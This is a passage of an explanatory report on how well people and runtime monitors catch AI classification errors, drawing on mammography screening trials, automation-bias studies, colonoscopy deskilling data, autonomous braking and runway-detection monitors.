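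Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis when they learned of this habit. For each scan, they estimated how likely its radiologists were to use Vara's viewer, based on who they were and whether the scan was tagged "normal". They gave the most weight to scans that could easily have ended up in either group. The result did not change when they also included the women's age, breast density and screening history, and a test with a made-up intervention showed almost no effect, as it should have. These checks make the result more credible, but no adjustment can remove the influence of unrecorded factors, such as a radiologist switching viewers because a scan looked odd.

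Vara also had a stake in the result. Christian Leibig, who led the simulation study and is a senior author of PRAIM, worked for the company. Inside Precision Medicine identifies Stefan Bunk, an author of both studies, as its chief technology officer. The lead researchers came from the University of Lübeck. The team published its anonymised data and code, so outsiders can check the calculations, but not earlier decisions such as how the software was set up at each site.

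#### What if nobody had read the "normal" scans?

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the software had cleared every scan it tagged "normal". Readings would have fallen by 56.7%. The AI group would have missed the 20 cancers found in those scans, but detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

The loss may have been greater than 20. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software had tagged "normal". At that rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The tag may have made radiologists less careful, since they spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on one with neither tag nor warning. But they may have moved some suspicious scans to the other viewer. With such small numbers, chance could also explain much of the gap.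 Alexander Katalinic, who led the study, suggested to Inside Precision Medicine that AI could replace one of the two readers, perhaps only for scans tagged "normal".

### MASAI

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) avoided PRAIM's main weakness by assigning women to the two groups at random. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that two radiologists read each scan in the control group without AI. In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

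The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were told to display only after their own reading. They were told to recall women with scores in the top 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they did not follow the AI automatically.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the final results after at least two years of follow-up. The table combines these results with the earlier counts and the interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

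| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. The trial mainly tested whether the rate of interval cancers would be at most 20% higher with AI. The rate was 12% lower, and its margin of error, from 35% lower to 18% higher, was within that limit. The trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because a difference of 11 cases could easily be chance. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), which is encouraging but could also be chance.

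The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without it. Two randomly assigned groups of this size should contain similar numbers of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Some of the difference may be chance. The rest probably consists of cancers that, in the control group, would go unnoticed until the next screening or would never cause symptoms. The control group's total includes neither kind, so double reading looks more sensitive than it was. However, every additional cancer found with AI raises the AI group's measured sensitivity, including any that never needed treatment.

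The additional cancers found at screening included 53 invasive and 23 in situ cancers. Detection of low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the type least likely to become dangerous, did not increase. This mix is more reassuring than in PRAIM, where most of the increase was in situ. The next round of screening will provide better evidence, because earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find in the AI group.

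#### A person still read every scan

At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial does not show that software can clear mammograms alone. Radiologists also had fewer scans to read twice, saw risk scores and could display the AI's marks. The trial tested these changes together and can't separate their effects, so a hospital that copied only the single reading might get worse results.

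The score measured how suspicious a scan looked, not how likely the AI was to be wrong. If a program says "cancer" whenever the risk is above 50%, it is most likely to be wrong when the risk is near 50% and least likely at either extreme. Decision referral sends those uncertain scans to a person. MASAI instead assigned a second reader to the highest-risk scans, where a missed cancer was most likely. This fits the cost rule, which depends on what a reading can prevent as well as how uncertain the software's result is.

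Most of the 3,800 scans with a score of 10 were normal. Even if they had included all 338 cancers found at screening, 91% would have had no detected cancer. Like DERM's labels, these scores would have been poor diagnoses, but they were useful for allocating radiologists' time.

If the AI gave a scan with a visible cancer a score of 3, no flag appeared, and the scan went to one radiologist instead of two. That radiologist could see the low score. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to help radiologists recall fewer healthy women when the risk was low and miss fewer cancers when it was high. But a low score could also lead a radiologist to overlook a cancer that the AI had missed. The interval cancer rate is the best available check on this danger, and it did not rise.

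According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already started to use AI in this way. Results from other designs are harder to apply to those regions. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, combined 13 studies and found that triage by AI kept cancer detection steady and reduced recalls by 11%. But 11 of the 13 studies were simulations on old scans, and the triage group combined MASAI, in which somebody always reads the low-risk scans, with designs in which nobody does. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average effect for MASAI and two other prospective studies, but advises against using it because the three were designed to answer different questions.

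### One million Norwegian scans

A Norwegian study offers better evidence on what would happen if no radiologist read the scans that AI classifies as normal. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, ran a later version of Vara's software on scans taken between 2004 and 2021. Two radiologists had read each scan at the time. Screening had detected 5,977 cancers, and another 1,812 were interval cancers.

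The researchers ranked the scans by score and counted how many of these cancers were among the most normal-looking 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%.

| Scans scored most normal | Screen-detected cancers among them | Interval cancers among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 (0.4%) | 342 (18.9%) |
| 70% | 107 (1.8%) | 625 (34.5%) |
| 80% | 200 (3.4%) | 838 (46.3%) |
| 90% | 423 (7.1%) | 1,116 (61.6%) |

At 70%, the software seems to miss almost none of the cancers in one column and a third of those in the other. If these scans were cleared automatically, 107 of the 732 women with cancer in this group would lose a timely diagnosis. Radiologists had already read the other 625 women's scans twice without detecting the cancer, so those women would have received the same result with or without the software.

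Hovda and colleagues therefore estimate that the programme's sensitivity would have fallen only from 76.7% to 75.3%, while radiologists would have had about 712,000 fewer scans to read. Radiologists had found cancer in one in 6,650 of those scans, compared with one in 52 of the remaining 30%. But for 12 of the 107 cancers that would have been missed, both radiologists had rated the scan at least moderately suspicious, and Hovda and colleagues think the AI should probably have given these scans a higher score.

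Many of the 625 interval cancers were probably invisible at screening. They were more often high-grade or triple negative, a fast-growing type, than the interval cancers that the AI had scored very high. Reviews of interval cancers suggest that a more careful reading might have found a few of them, but these records can't show how many.

The AI scores gave some information about cancers that the radiologists had missed. If the scores had been unrelated to interval cancers, the 70% of scans with the lowest scores would have accounted for about 70% of these cancers, not 34.5%. The 3% of scans with the highest scores accounted for 344 interval cancers (19%), and in about two-thirds of these cases both radiologists had rated the scan negative. A warning like the one in PRAIM might have led to earlier diagnoses for some of these women. However, Hovda and colleagues did not check whether the high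 scores were based on the place where the tumour later appeared, so some of them may have been coincidental.

### A threshold that no longer fitted

All these designs work only if a score means the same thing in use as it did when engineers set the threshold. In MASAI, Transpara's settings were meant to give about 10% of scans a score of 10, but only 7.2% received one. The mismatch was larger when Google and the NHS tried an AI system at two London screening services.

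Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested the AI system on old scans from 115,973 women. It found 54.1% of cancers, while the first human reader found 43.7%. Both figures are low because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those found at the next screening. The AI flagged 91.3% of the cancers found at the original screening and 25% of the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Its specificity was 94.3%, slightly lower than the first reader's 95.2%.

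Google intends the AI to replace the second reader, with a person settling disagreements. In a simulation on the old scans, this reduced radiologists' total reading time by 32%, although arbitration readings rose by 60%. The threshold strongly affects the time saved, because each unnecessary recall by the AI creates a disagreement that someone has to resolve.

The researchers then ran the system in the background on new scans from late 2023 and early 2024, and its answers did not affect any patient's care. They had chosen a threshold for each service using scans from around 2016. After about two weeks, they compared the AI's recall rate, the share of women it would have called back, with the first reader's.

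| | AI, old threshold | First reader | AI, new threshold | First reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

With the old threshold, the AI would have recalled two to three times as many women as the first reader. The researchers reset the threshold, aiming for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. The AI's rate narrowly met this target at service 1, but was still more than five points above the first reader's at service 2.

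The AI still told cancers from normal scans as well as before. The chance that a breast with cancer scored higher than one without was 0.98 on both the old and the new scans. But the scores had shifted upwards, so a threshold that once flagged a small group of suspicious scans now included many normal ones. Newer X-ray machines were one likely cause. Even in the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model, compared with 6.3% on its predecessor from the same manufacturer. The mix of patients had also changed, and the human readers had become more selective.

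The researchers had to rely on recall rates because they did not yet know which women had cancer. Recall rates are available quickly, but they vary from week to week and don't show whether the AI is recalling the right women. The whole trial included only 73 screen-detected cancers, too few to measure a small change in sensitivity. If the newer machines had lowered the scores instead, the recall rate would have fallen, and the missed cancers could have taken up to three years to appear.

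## Do reviewers correct the errors sent to them?

An error flag is useful only if the person who receives the image corrects the answer. At Kenwood, the reviewers recognised the false gun alert, but police came anyway. Often, though, reviewers don't recognise the error. One reason is automation bias, which may have made the face match in the Lipps case look more convincing. Another is that people overlook things they rarely see.

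### Following wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a rating for each one, but the system was fake. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

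| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so the gap reflects both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from correct ones. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the radiologists were not using a real product.

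According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists in a 2026 experiment in Milan read 200 mammograms that were also rated by a real AI system. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the altered ratings in 65 of 180 readings (36%). The least experienced radiologists did so in 42% of readings, and the most experienced in 30%.

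Experience gave more protection in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers judged 20 scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable 23% of the time, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time with or without AI. Each group gave only 30 ratings of these scans, so the difference between the groups is uncertain.

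Other studies report much lower rates of harm, partly because they count harm differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. Wrong AI advice led them to overturn a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), while correct advice led them to fix a wrong one in 29. Time pressure made the harmful changes more severe but not more frequent. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which accuracy improved overall with AI and got worse in only 0.6% of observations.

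These low percentages include all the images the AI got right. If an AI is wrong on 5% of images and readers follow its wrong answers a third of the time, they follow a wrong answer on fewer than 2% of all images. For a review queue, the one-third rate matters more, because the queue is meant to collect the AI's errors.

People can also trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement. If a radiologist and an AI both react to the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings. They concluded that it is usually best to give a case either to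 a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI advice.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Review software should therefore make changing an answer as easy as confirming it.

### Overlooking what is rare

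*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed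 in the clinic, so those seven were visible. The radiologists knew the laboratory session was a test, which may explain part of the difference. A test that varied only the share of cancers would be almost impossible in a clinic, because radiologists would notice if half their patients had cancer.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could tell them from other things about as well as when they were common, but required more evidence before reporting one. This shift was large, averaging 1.8 standard deviations, although publication bias may have inflated it. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners were not clearly less affected than novices. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) gives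 a different explanation, based on a study of 60 people. If mind wandering is the main cause, breaks may help more than encouraging people to report doubtful cases.

#### A queue of false flags

Flagging makes errors less rare for the reviewer. In the earlier SafetyCage example with a 2% error rate, about 18% of the flagged answers were wrong, so errors were nine times as common among flagged answers as among all answers. But when the classifier's error rate was 0.1%, only 1.1% of the flagged answers were wrong, which is close to the target frequency at which Wolfe's participants missed 30% of targets. A reviewer who has just confirmed 90 answers in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too.

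The comparison is only rough, because these experiments varied how often a target appeared, not how often a flag was false, and because checking a label is a different task from searching for an object. If the reviewer doesn't see the AI's label, the share of flagged images that show disease may matter more than the share of wrong labels.

Feedback can strengthen or weaken the effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that there was no target. If reviewers learned immediately about each false flag, they could therefore come to dismiss flags. Wolfe and colleagues had more success when they gave feedback only during short bursts of images in which targets were common. People then remained readier to report targets in the long stretches between bursts. A hospital could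 similarly give reviewers an occasional batch that contains many known errors.

Caruso and colleagues describe another experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers reversed the effect and made people too ready to report cancer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* also reports a benefit from misleading feedback, but a hospital could hardly keep deceiving its radiologists about their mistakes.

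### What to show the reviewer

A reviewer can receive a flagged image with the AI's answer, with only a note that the AI deferred, or with no message. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested these options on 198 online participants. Each participant judged whether an animal was present in each of 80 wildlife camera photographs. The AI had deferred on all of them, and the researchers chose photographs so that its answer was right for exactly half. The table shows how often participants were right. The two approximate figures are derived from the study's averages.

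| | AI's answer hidden | AI's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not told that the AI deferred | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Told that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

Participants were most accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred but weren't shown its answer. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message led participants to expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder. Without the message, showing a correct answer raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, while showing a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points. Correct answers had less effect because participants already agreed with most of them.

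By these figures, showing reviewers the AI's answer would raise their average accuracy if the AI were right on more than 63% of the flagged images. In the SafetyCage queue with a 2% error rate, it would be right on about 82%. Reviewers who see the answer would overturn fewer correct answers, but they would also correct fewer errors, and correcting errors is the purpose of the review. A hospital should measure overturned correct answers and corrected errors separately.

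The participants also struggled with the same photographs as the AI. When they couldn't see its answer, they correctly classified 66.3% of the photographs that it had got right and 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than guessing. Reviewers may therefore correct fewer flagged errors than their accuracy on ordinary images suggests. The participants were not wildlife experts, but two experts who took the test also did better when they knew that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the exact pattern to hold for other kinds of image or for more expert reviewers.

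#### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another option is to show the AI's answer only after the reviewer has decided. Kunar tested this with software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The participants had no training in reading mammograms, and one image in ten contained a cancer. They missed fewer cancers when the marks appeared after their own search than when the marks were there from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. When they could choose whether to see the marks, they chose to see them in only 34% of trials.

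Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's output still sometimes abandon a correct decision. In the Milan study, radiologists who had already made their own reading changed it to match a wrong AI rating in 34% of cases, almost the same as the 36% when the AI's rating came first. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants also judged X-ray images before seeing the AI's output. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students.

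However, professionals don't always defer to the AI. In PRAIM, where warnings appeared after the first reading, radiologists rejected about half of them. Review software could save the reviewer's first decision and send the image to a second person if the reviewer changes that decision to match the AI. People may still search less carefully if they expect software to catch what they miss. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people looked at less of the image in this situation.

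#### Heatmaps and warnings

The Milan researchers also tried heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's answer. The radiologists followed wrong ratings in 18% of readings with heatmaps, compared with 36% when the AI's rating came first without a heatmap. A heatmap might help a radiologist notice that the AI is reacting to something irrelevant. But the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice before the heatmap session, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Pesapane, who led the Milan study, warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap shows which areas influenced the AI but not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

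There is less evidence about showing the AI's confidence. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) put a text message beside each mammogram instead of marking the image, and found that how certain the message sounded affected cancer detection. A general warning may also help. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that people who knew about the software's failures beforehand relied on it less, but still benefited from it when it was right.

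### Images without a flag

People who rely on flags may look less closely at unflagged images. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this with ten experienced NHS mammogram readers. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI, then again with it six weeks later. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, or from about ten cancers to five or six. Eye tracking showed that they also fixated on slightly fewer points per second in these cases.

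By contrast, readers' specificity on the 14 normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers therefore want manufacturers to focus on reducing missed cancers without adding many more marks. Readers spent a median of 25 seconds on a case with no marks and 34 seconds on one with four or more.

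The test contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening would, so the drop from 71% to 39% is not an estimate of what happens in a clinic. MASAI is somewhat reassuring, because the rate of interval cancers did not rise when radiologists could see the AI's scores.

Spending less time on unmarked areas can help if the AI is right. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that with AI they looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and were better at telling cancers from normal scans. But looking less at unmarked areas is dangerous when the AI has missed a cancer there.

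### Loss of skill

Reviewers who work with AI every day may get worse at reading images without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested for this effect among doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths, and they switched it on only on certain days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

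The share of these examinations in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The confidence interval for this six-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Loss of skill is only one possible explanation for the drop in detection rates. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have spent less time looking for growths, but the researchers had no data on this. The patients also differed between the two periods, although adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest drops, which could happen if those rates had been high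 partly by chance.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, more than without AI in the same period but less than before the centres had AI. Something other than the absence of AI, such as the heavier workload, may therefore have lowered detection in both groups. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that exposure to AI had made the doctors worse at finding adenomas without it. If so, trials that compare examinations with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit.

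In a reply with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who rely on AI for one task may redirect their attention to other tasks. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is wrong or unavailable. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate checks of performance with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues responded that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and they called for rigorous trials. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of another colonoscopy study reassuring.

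Three months is a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill. If AI did cause the drop, reduced attention seems a more likely reason, and it might be easier to reverse.

### The combined correction rate

The share of all errors that a review system corrects is the share it flags multiplied by the share of flagged errors that reviewers correct. If the system flags 60% of errors and reviewers correct 70% of those, it corrects 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% of errors. The other 58% remain, either because the system didn't flag them or because the reviewer accepted the wrong answer.

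Reviewers can also change correct answers into wrong ones. The table applies these rates to the earlier SafetyCage example of 100,000 images and assumes that reviewers wrongly change 5% of the correct answers they check.

| | 2% error rate | 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 2,000 | 100 |
| Errors flagged | 1,200 | 60 |
| Errors corrected | 840 | 42 |
| False flags | 5,292 | 5,395 |
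| New errors made by reviewers | 265 | 270 |
| Errors after review | 1,425 | 328 |

Review reduces the number of errors by 29% with the less accurate classifier but more than triples it with the more accurate one. To avoid increasing the total with the more accurate classifier, reviewers would have to wrongly change fewer than 0.8% of the correct answers they check. Review could still be worthwhile if it corrected missed melanomas and the new errors were mostly unnecessary biopsies.

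If reviewers corrected 90% of the flagged errors instead of 70%, the system would correct 54% of all errors. If the flag caught 80% of errors and reviewers still corrected 70% of those, the system would correct 56%. But a more sensitive flag usually also flags more correct classifications, which could make reviewers less likely to notice the errors.

To improve reviewers' decisions, researchers have tested deferral messages, delayed AI answers, heatmaps, warnings about the AI's failures and changes to feedback. Practice with the AI switched off is still only a recommendation. The tests took place outside normal work, often with untrained participants, so a hospital can't use their results to predict its own correction rate. It could estimate that rate by adding images the AI is known to have misclassified to the review queue, along with correctly classified ones to measure how often reviewers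 make new errors.

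## What can a system do when there is no time to ask a person?

A radiologist can leave a flagged mammogram until the next morning. A car or a landing aircraft keeps moving while a person decides, so its software often has to respond to a doubtful classification before anyone can check it. Any automatic response, such as braking, has a downside when the flag is false.

### Why a driver may take over too late

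A car travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph) needs about 45 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. Each second of delay before braking adds 25 metres. The delays in the table are assumptions.

| Who brakes | Assumed delay | Distance before braking | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.5 s | 13 m | 57 m |
| Driver watching the road | 1.5 s | 38 m | 82 m |
| Driver who first has to look up | 4 s | 100 m | 145 m |
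| Remote operator who has to study the video | 10 s | 250 m | 295 m |

If the cameras detect an obstacle 100 metres ahead, either the software or a driver watching the road can stop the car in time. A driver who needs four seconds to respond starts braking only as the car hits the obstacle, and a remote operator is still studying the video at that point.

How quickly a driver responds to an alert depends on what the driver is doing. In Tempe, an alert 2.6 seconds before impact, triggered by the changing labels, would have given the operator about one second to look up, see the woman and start braking at 7 metres per second squared in order to stop before hitting her.

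Some drivers may not respond at all. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes an October 2026 crash in Fairfield, California, in which a Tesla entered a closed stretch of motorway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving switched on. Drivers have to supervise this driver-assistance system. Investigators have not confirmed that it was active at impact.

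When an aircraft is landing, the time available to ask the pilot depends on the distance to the runway. At 140 knots, a typical airliner approach speed, the last three nautical miles take 77 seconds, long enough for a pilot to check the instruments and take over, but the last 0.08 nautical miles take only two seconds.

### What the vehicle can do by itself

The cost rule for medical review also applies here, with the cost of the automatic response in place of the reviewer's fee. Suppose hitting a pedestrian costs £2 million, a gentle slowdown costs £2 in lost time, and an emergency stop costs £2,000 on average because the car might be hit from behind. As long as a slowdown can still prevent the collision, it is worthwhile if the chance of a collision is above one in a million. Once only an emergency stop would help, stopping is worthwhile only if the chance is above one in 1,000. An early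 flag is therefore useful even if it is often false.

Slowing down also gives a person more time. If fog limits the view to 60 metres, a car whose software brakes after half a second can travel at about 26 metres per second and still stop within that distance, while a car that depends on a driver who needs three seconds can travel at only 15. Stopping completely is riskier, because the next driver in the fog may not see a stationary car.

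A second sensor can help if it fails in different situations from the first. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 5% of obstacles and each raise a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes, independently of each other. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses 0.25% of obstacles but brakes unnecessarily in about 2% of empty scenes. If it waits for both to agree, it almost never brakes unnecessarily but misses nearly 10% of obstacles. The 0.25% figure would be too optimistic for two cameras behind the same windscreen, since the same glare can blind both.

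A system can wait briefly for more images. At 20 images per second, five more take a quarter of a second, during which the car travels about six metres. The extra images can correct an error caused by a brief reflection, but they won't help if the network consistently mislabels the object. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking shows the danger of waiting too long.

An aircraft can abort the landing, climb and try again, which pilots call a go-around. A false flag wastes fuel and several minutes and disrupts the aircraft queuing behind. Climbing away close to the ground has its own risks, and an aircraft short of fuel cannot do it many times.

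Remote operators are most useful for decisions that can wait. A car that has stopped behind a lorry could ask an operator whether the lorry is parked and whether it may cross the centre line to pass. A minute's delay would hold up traffic but endanger few people. If 1,000 cars each asked one such question an hour and each answer took two minutes, the service would need at least 34 operators on duty. Every false alarm would add to their work.

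### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests how well software can identify when its own detection of a runway should be rejected. An aircraft could calculate its position from where the runway appears in a camera image, but if the software locates the runway incorrectly in the image, the calculated position will be wrong. The researchers trained a small object detector on 6,410 computer-generated images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

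An answer counted as correct only if the detector's box closely matched the true box around the runway. The area the two boxes shared, divided by the total area they covered, had to be at least 0.7. An image with a missed runway or an extra box counted as an error.

#### What each monitor checks

The first monitor checks the operating conditions using the aircraft's position and orientation, which satellite navigation and motion sensors could supply. It rejects an image if the aircraft is outside the range the engineers designed the system for. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, descending at an angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and banked by no more than 10 degrees. The design also requires clear daylight, but the monitor couldn't check this because the images came without weather data.

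The second monitor looks for unfamiliar images. It measures brightness, colour saturation, the variety of pixel values and the number of edges, then rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. It does this before the detector runs, so it doesn't use the detector's answer.

The third monitor checks for signs of a model error. Like SafetyCage, it is based on the network's internal values for correct answers. During set-up, a program records the detector's internal values for correctly detected runways, groups similar ones together and notes the range of values in each group. In use, the monitor rejects a detection whose values fall outside all of these ranges.

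#### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Dario and colleagues used three measures, each a share of all images:

- Safety gain is the share that the detector gets wrong and the monitor rejects.
- Residual hazard is the share that the detector gets wrong and the monitor accepts. It is the same quantity as generalized risk.
- Availability cost is the share that the detector gets right and the monitor rejects.

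Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the detector's error rate, which was 0.202. The study also reports that the detector found 78.1% of the runways. Each image shows exactly one runway, so this would imply an error rate of at least 0.219. The two error rates may differ because they come from different confidence thresholds.

The table gives the results per 1,000 images. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, shows how many errors the system would remove by rejecting the same number of images at random.

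| Monitors | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct answers rejected | Errors rejected at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 46 | 156 | 159 | 41 |
| Unfamiliar images | 41 | 161 | 150 | 39 |
| Model errors | 40 | 162 | 66 | 21 |
| Operating conditions and unfamiliar images | 74 | 127 | 275 | 70 |
| Operating conditions and model errors | 74 | 127 | 203 | 56 |
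| Unfamiliar images and model errors | 71 | 131 | 202 | 55 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 82 |

The first two monitors together reduced residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.127, with an availability cost of 0.275. Replacing the unfamiliar-image monitor with the model-error monitor lowered the availability cost to 0.203 and left residual hazard unchanged. All three together removed almost half the errors but also wrongly rejected 31% of the images.

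Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gains nearly equal the sum of the separate gains. This is less impressive given that, on these images, the first two monitors removed hardly more errors than random rejection would have (last column). Only the model-error monitor did much better, removing almost twice as many. With all three in use, 17.7% of accepted answers were still wrong, compared with 20.2% without any monitor.

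This comparison somewhat understates the value of the operating-conditions monitor, which is meant to keep the system within the limits engineers designed and tested it for. A correct answer outside those limits may be luck, and a regulator might want the system to reject it anyway. Engineers can also write this monitor as fixed rules, which makes it easier to verify than a neural network.

#### Fog, blur and noise

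The researchers then damaged the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The operating-conditions monitor could not detect the damage because it did not change the recorded position and orientation. The table shows four of the 15 tests. Each figure is a share of all images.

| Damage | Detector wrong | Errors accepted, unfamiliar-image monitor | Correct answers rejected, same monitor | Errors accepted, model-error monitor |
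|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% |
| Severe noise | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 76.9% |
| Slight defocus | 24.6% | 17.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% |

The unfamiliar-image monitor was much more useful here. With severe noise, it rejected every image, which was reasonable because the detector was wrong on most of them. The model-error monitor accepted nearly all the errors, probably because the noise also disturbed the internal values it relies on. Neither monitor worked well on the frosted blur. The unfamiliar-image monitor rejected about 19% of the blurred images, the same share as for undamaged images, so the blur evidently left the four image properties within their usual ranges.

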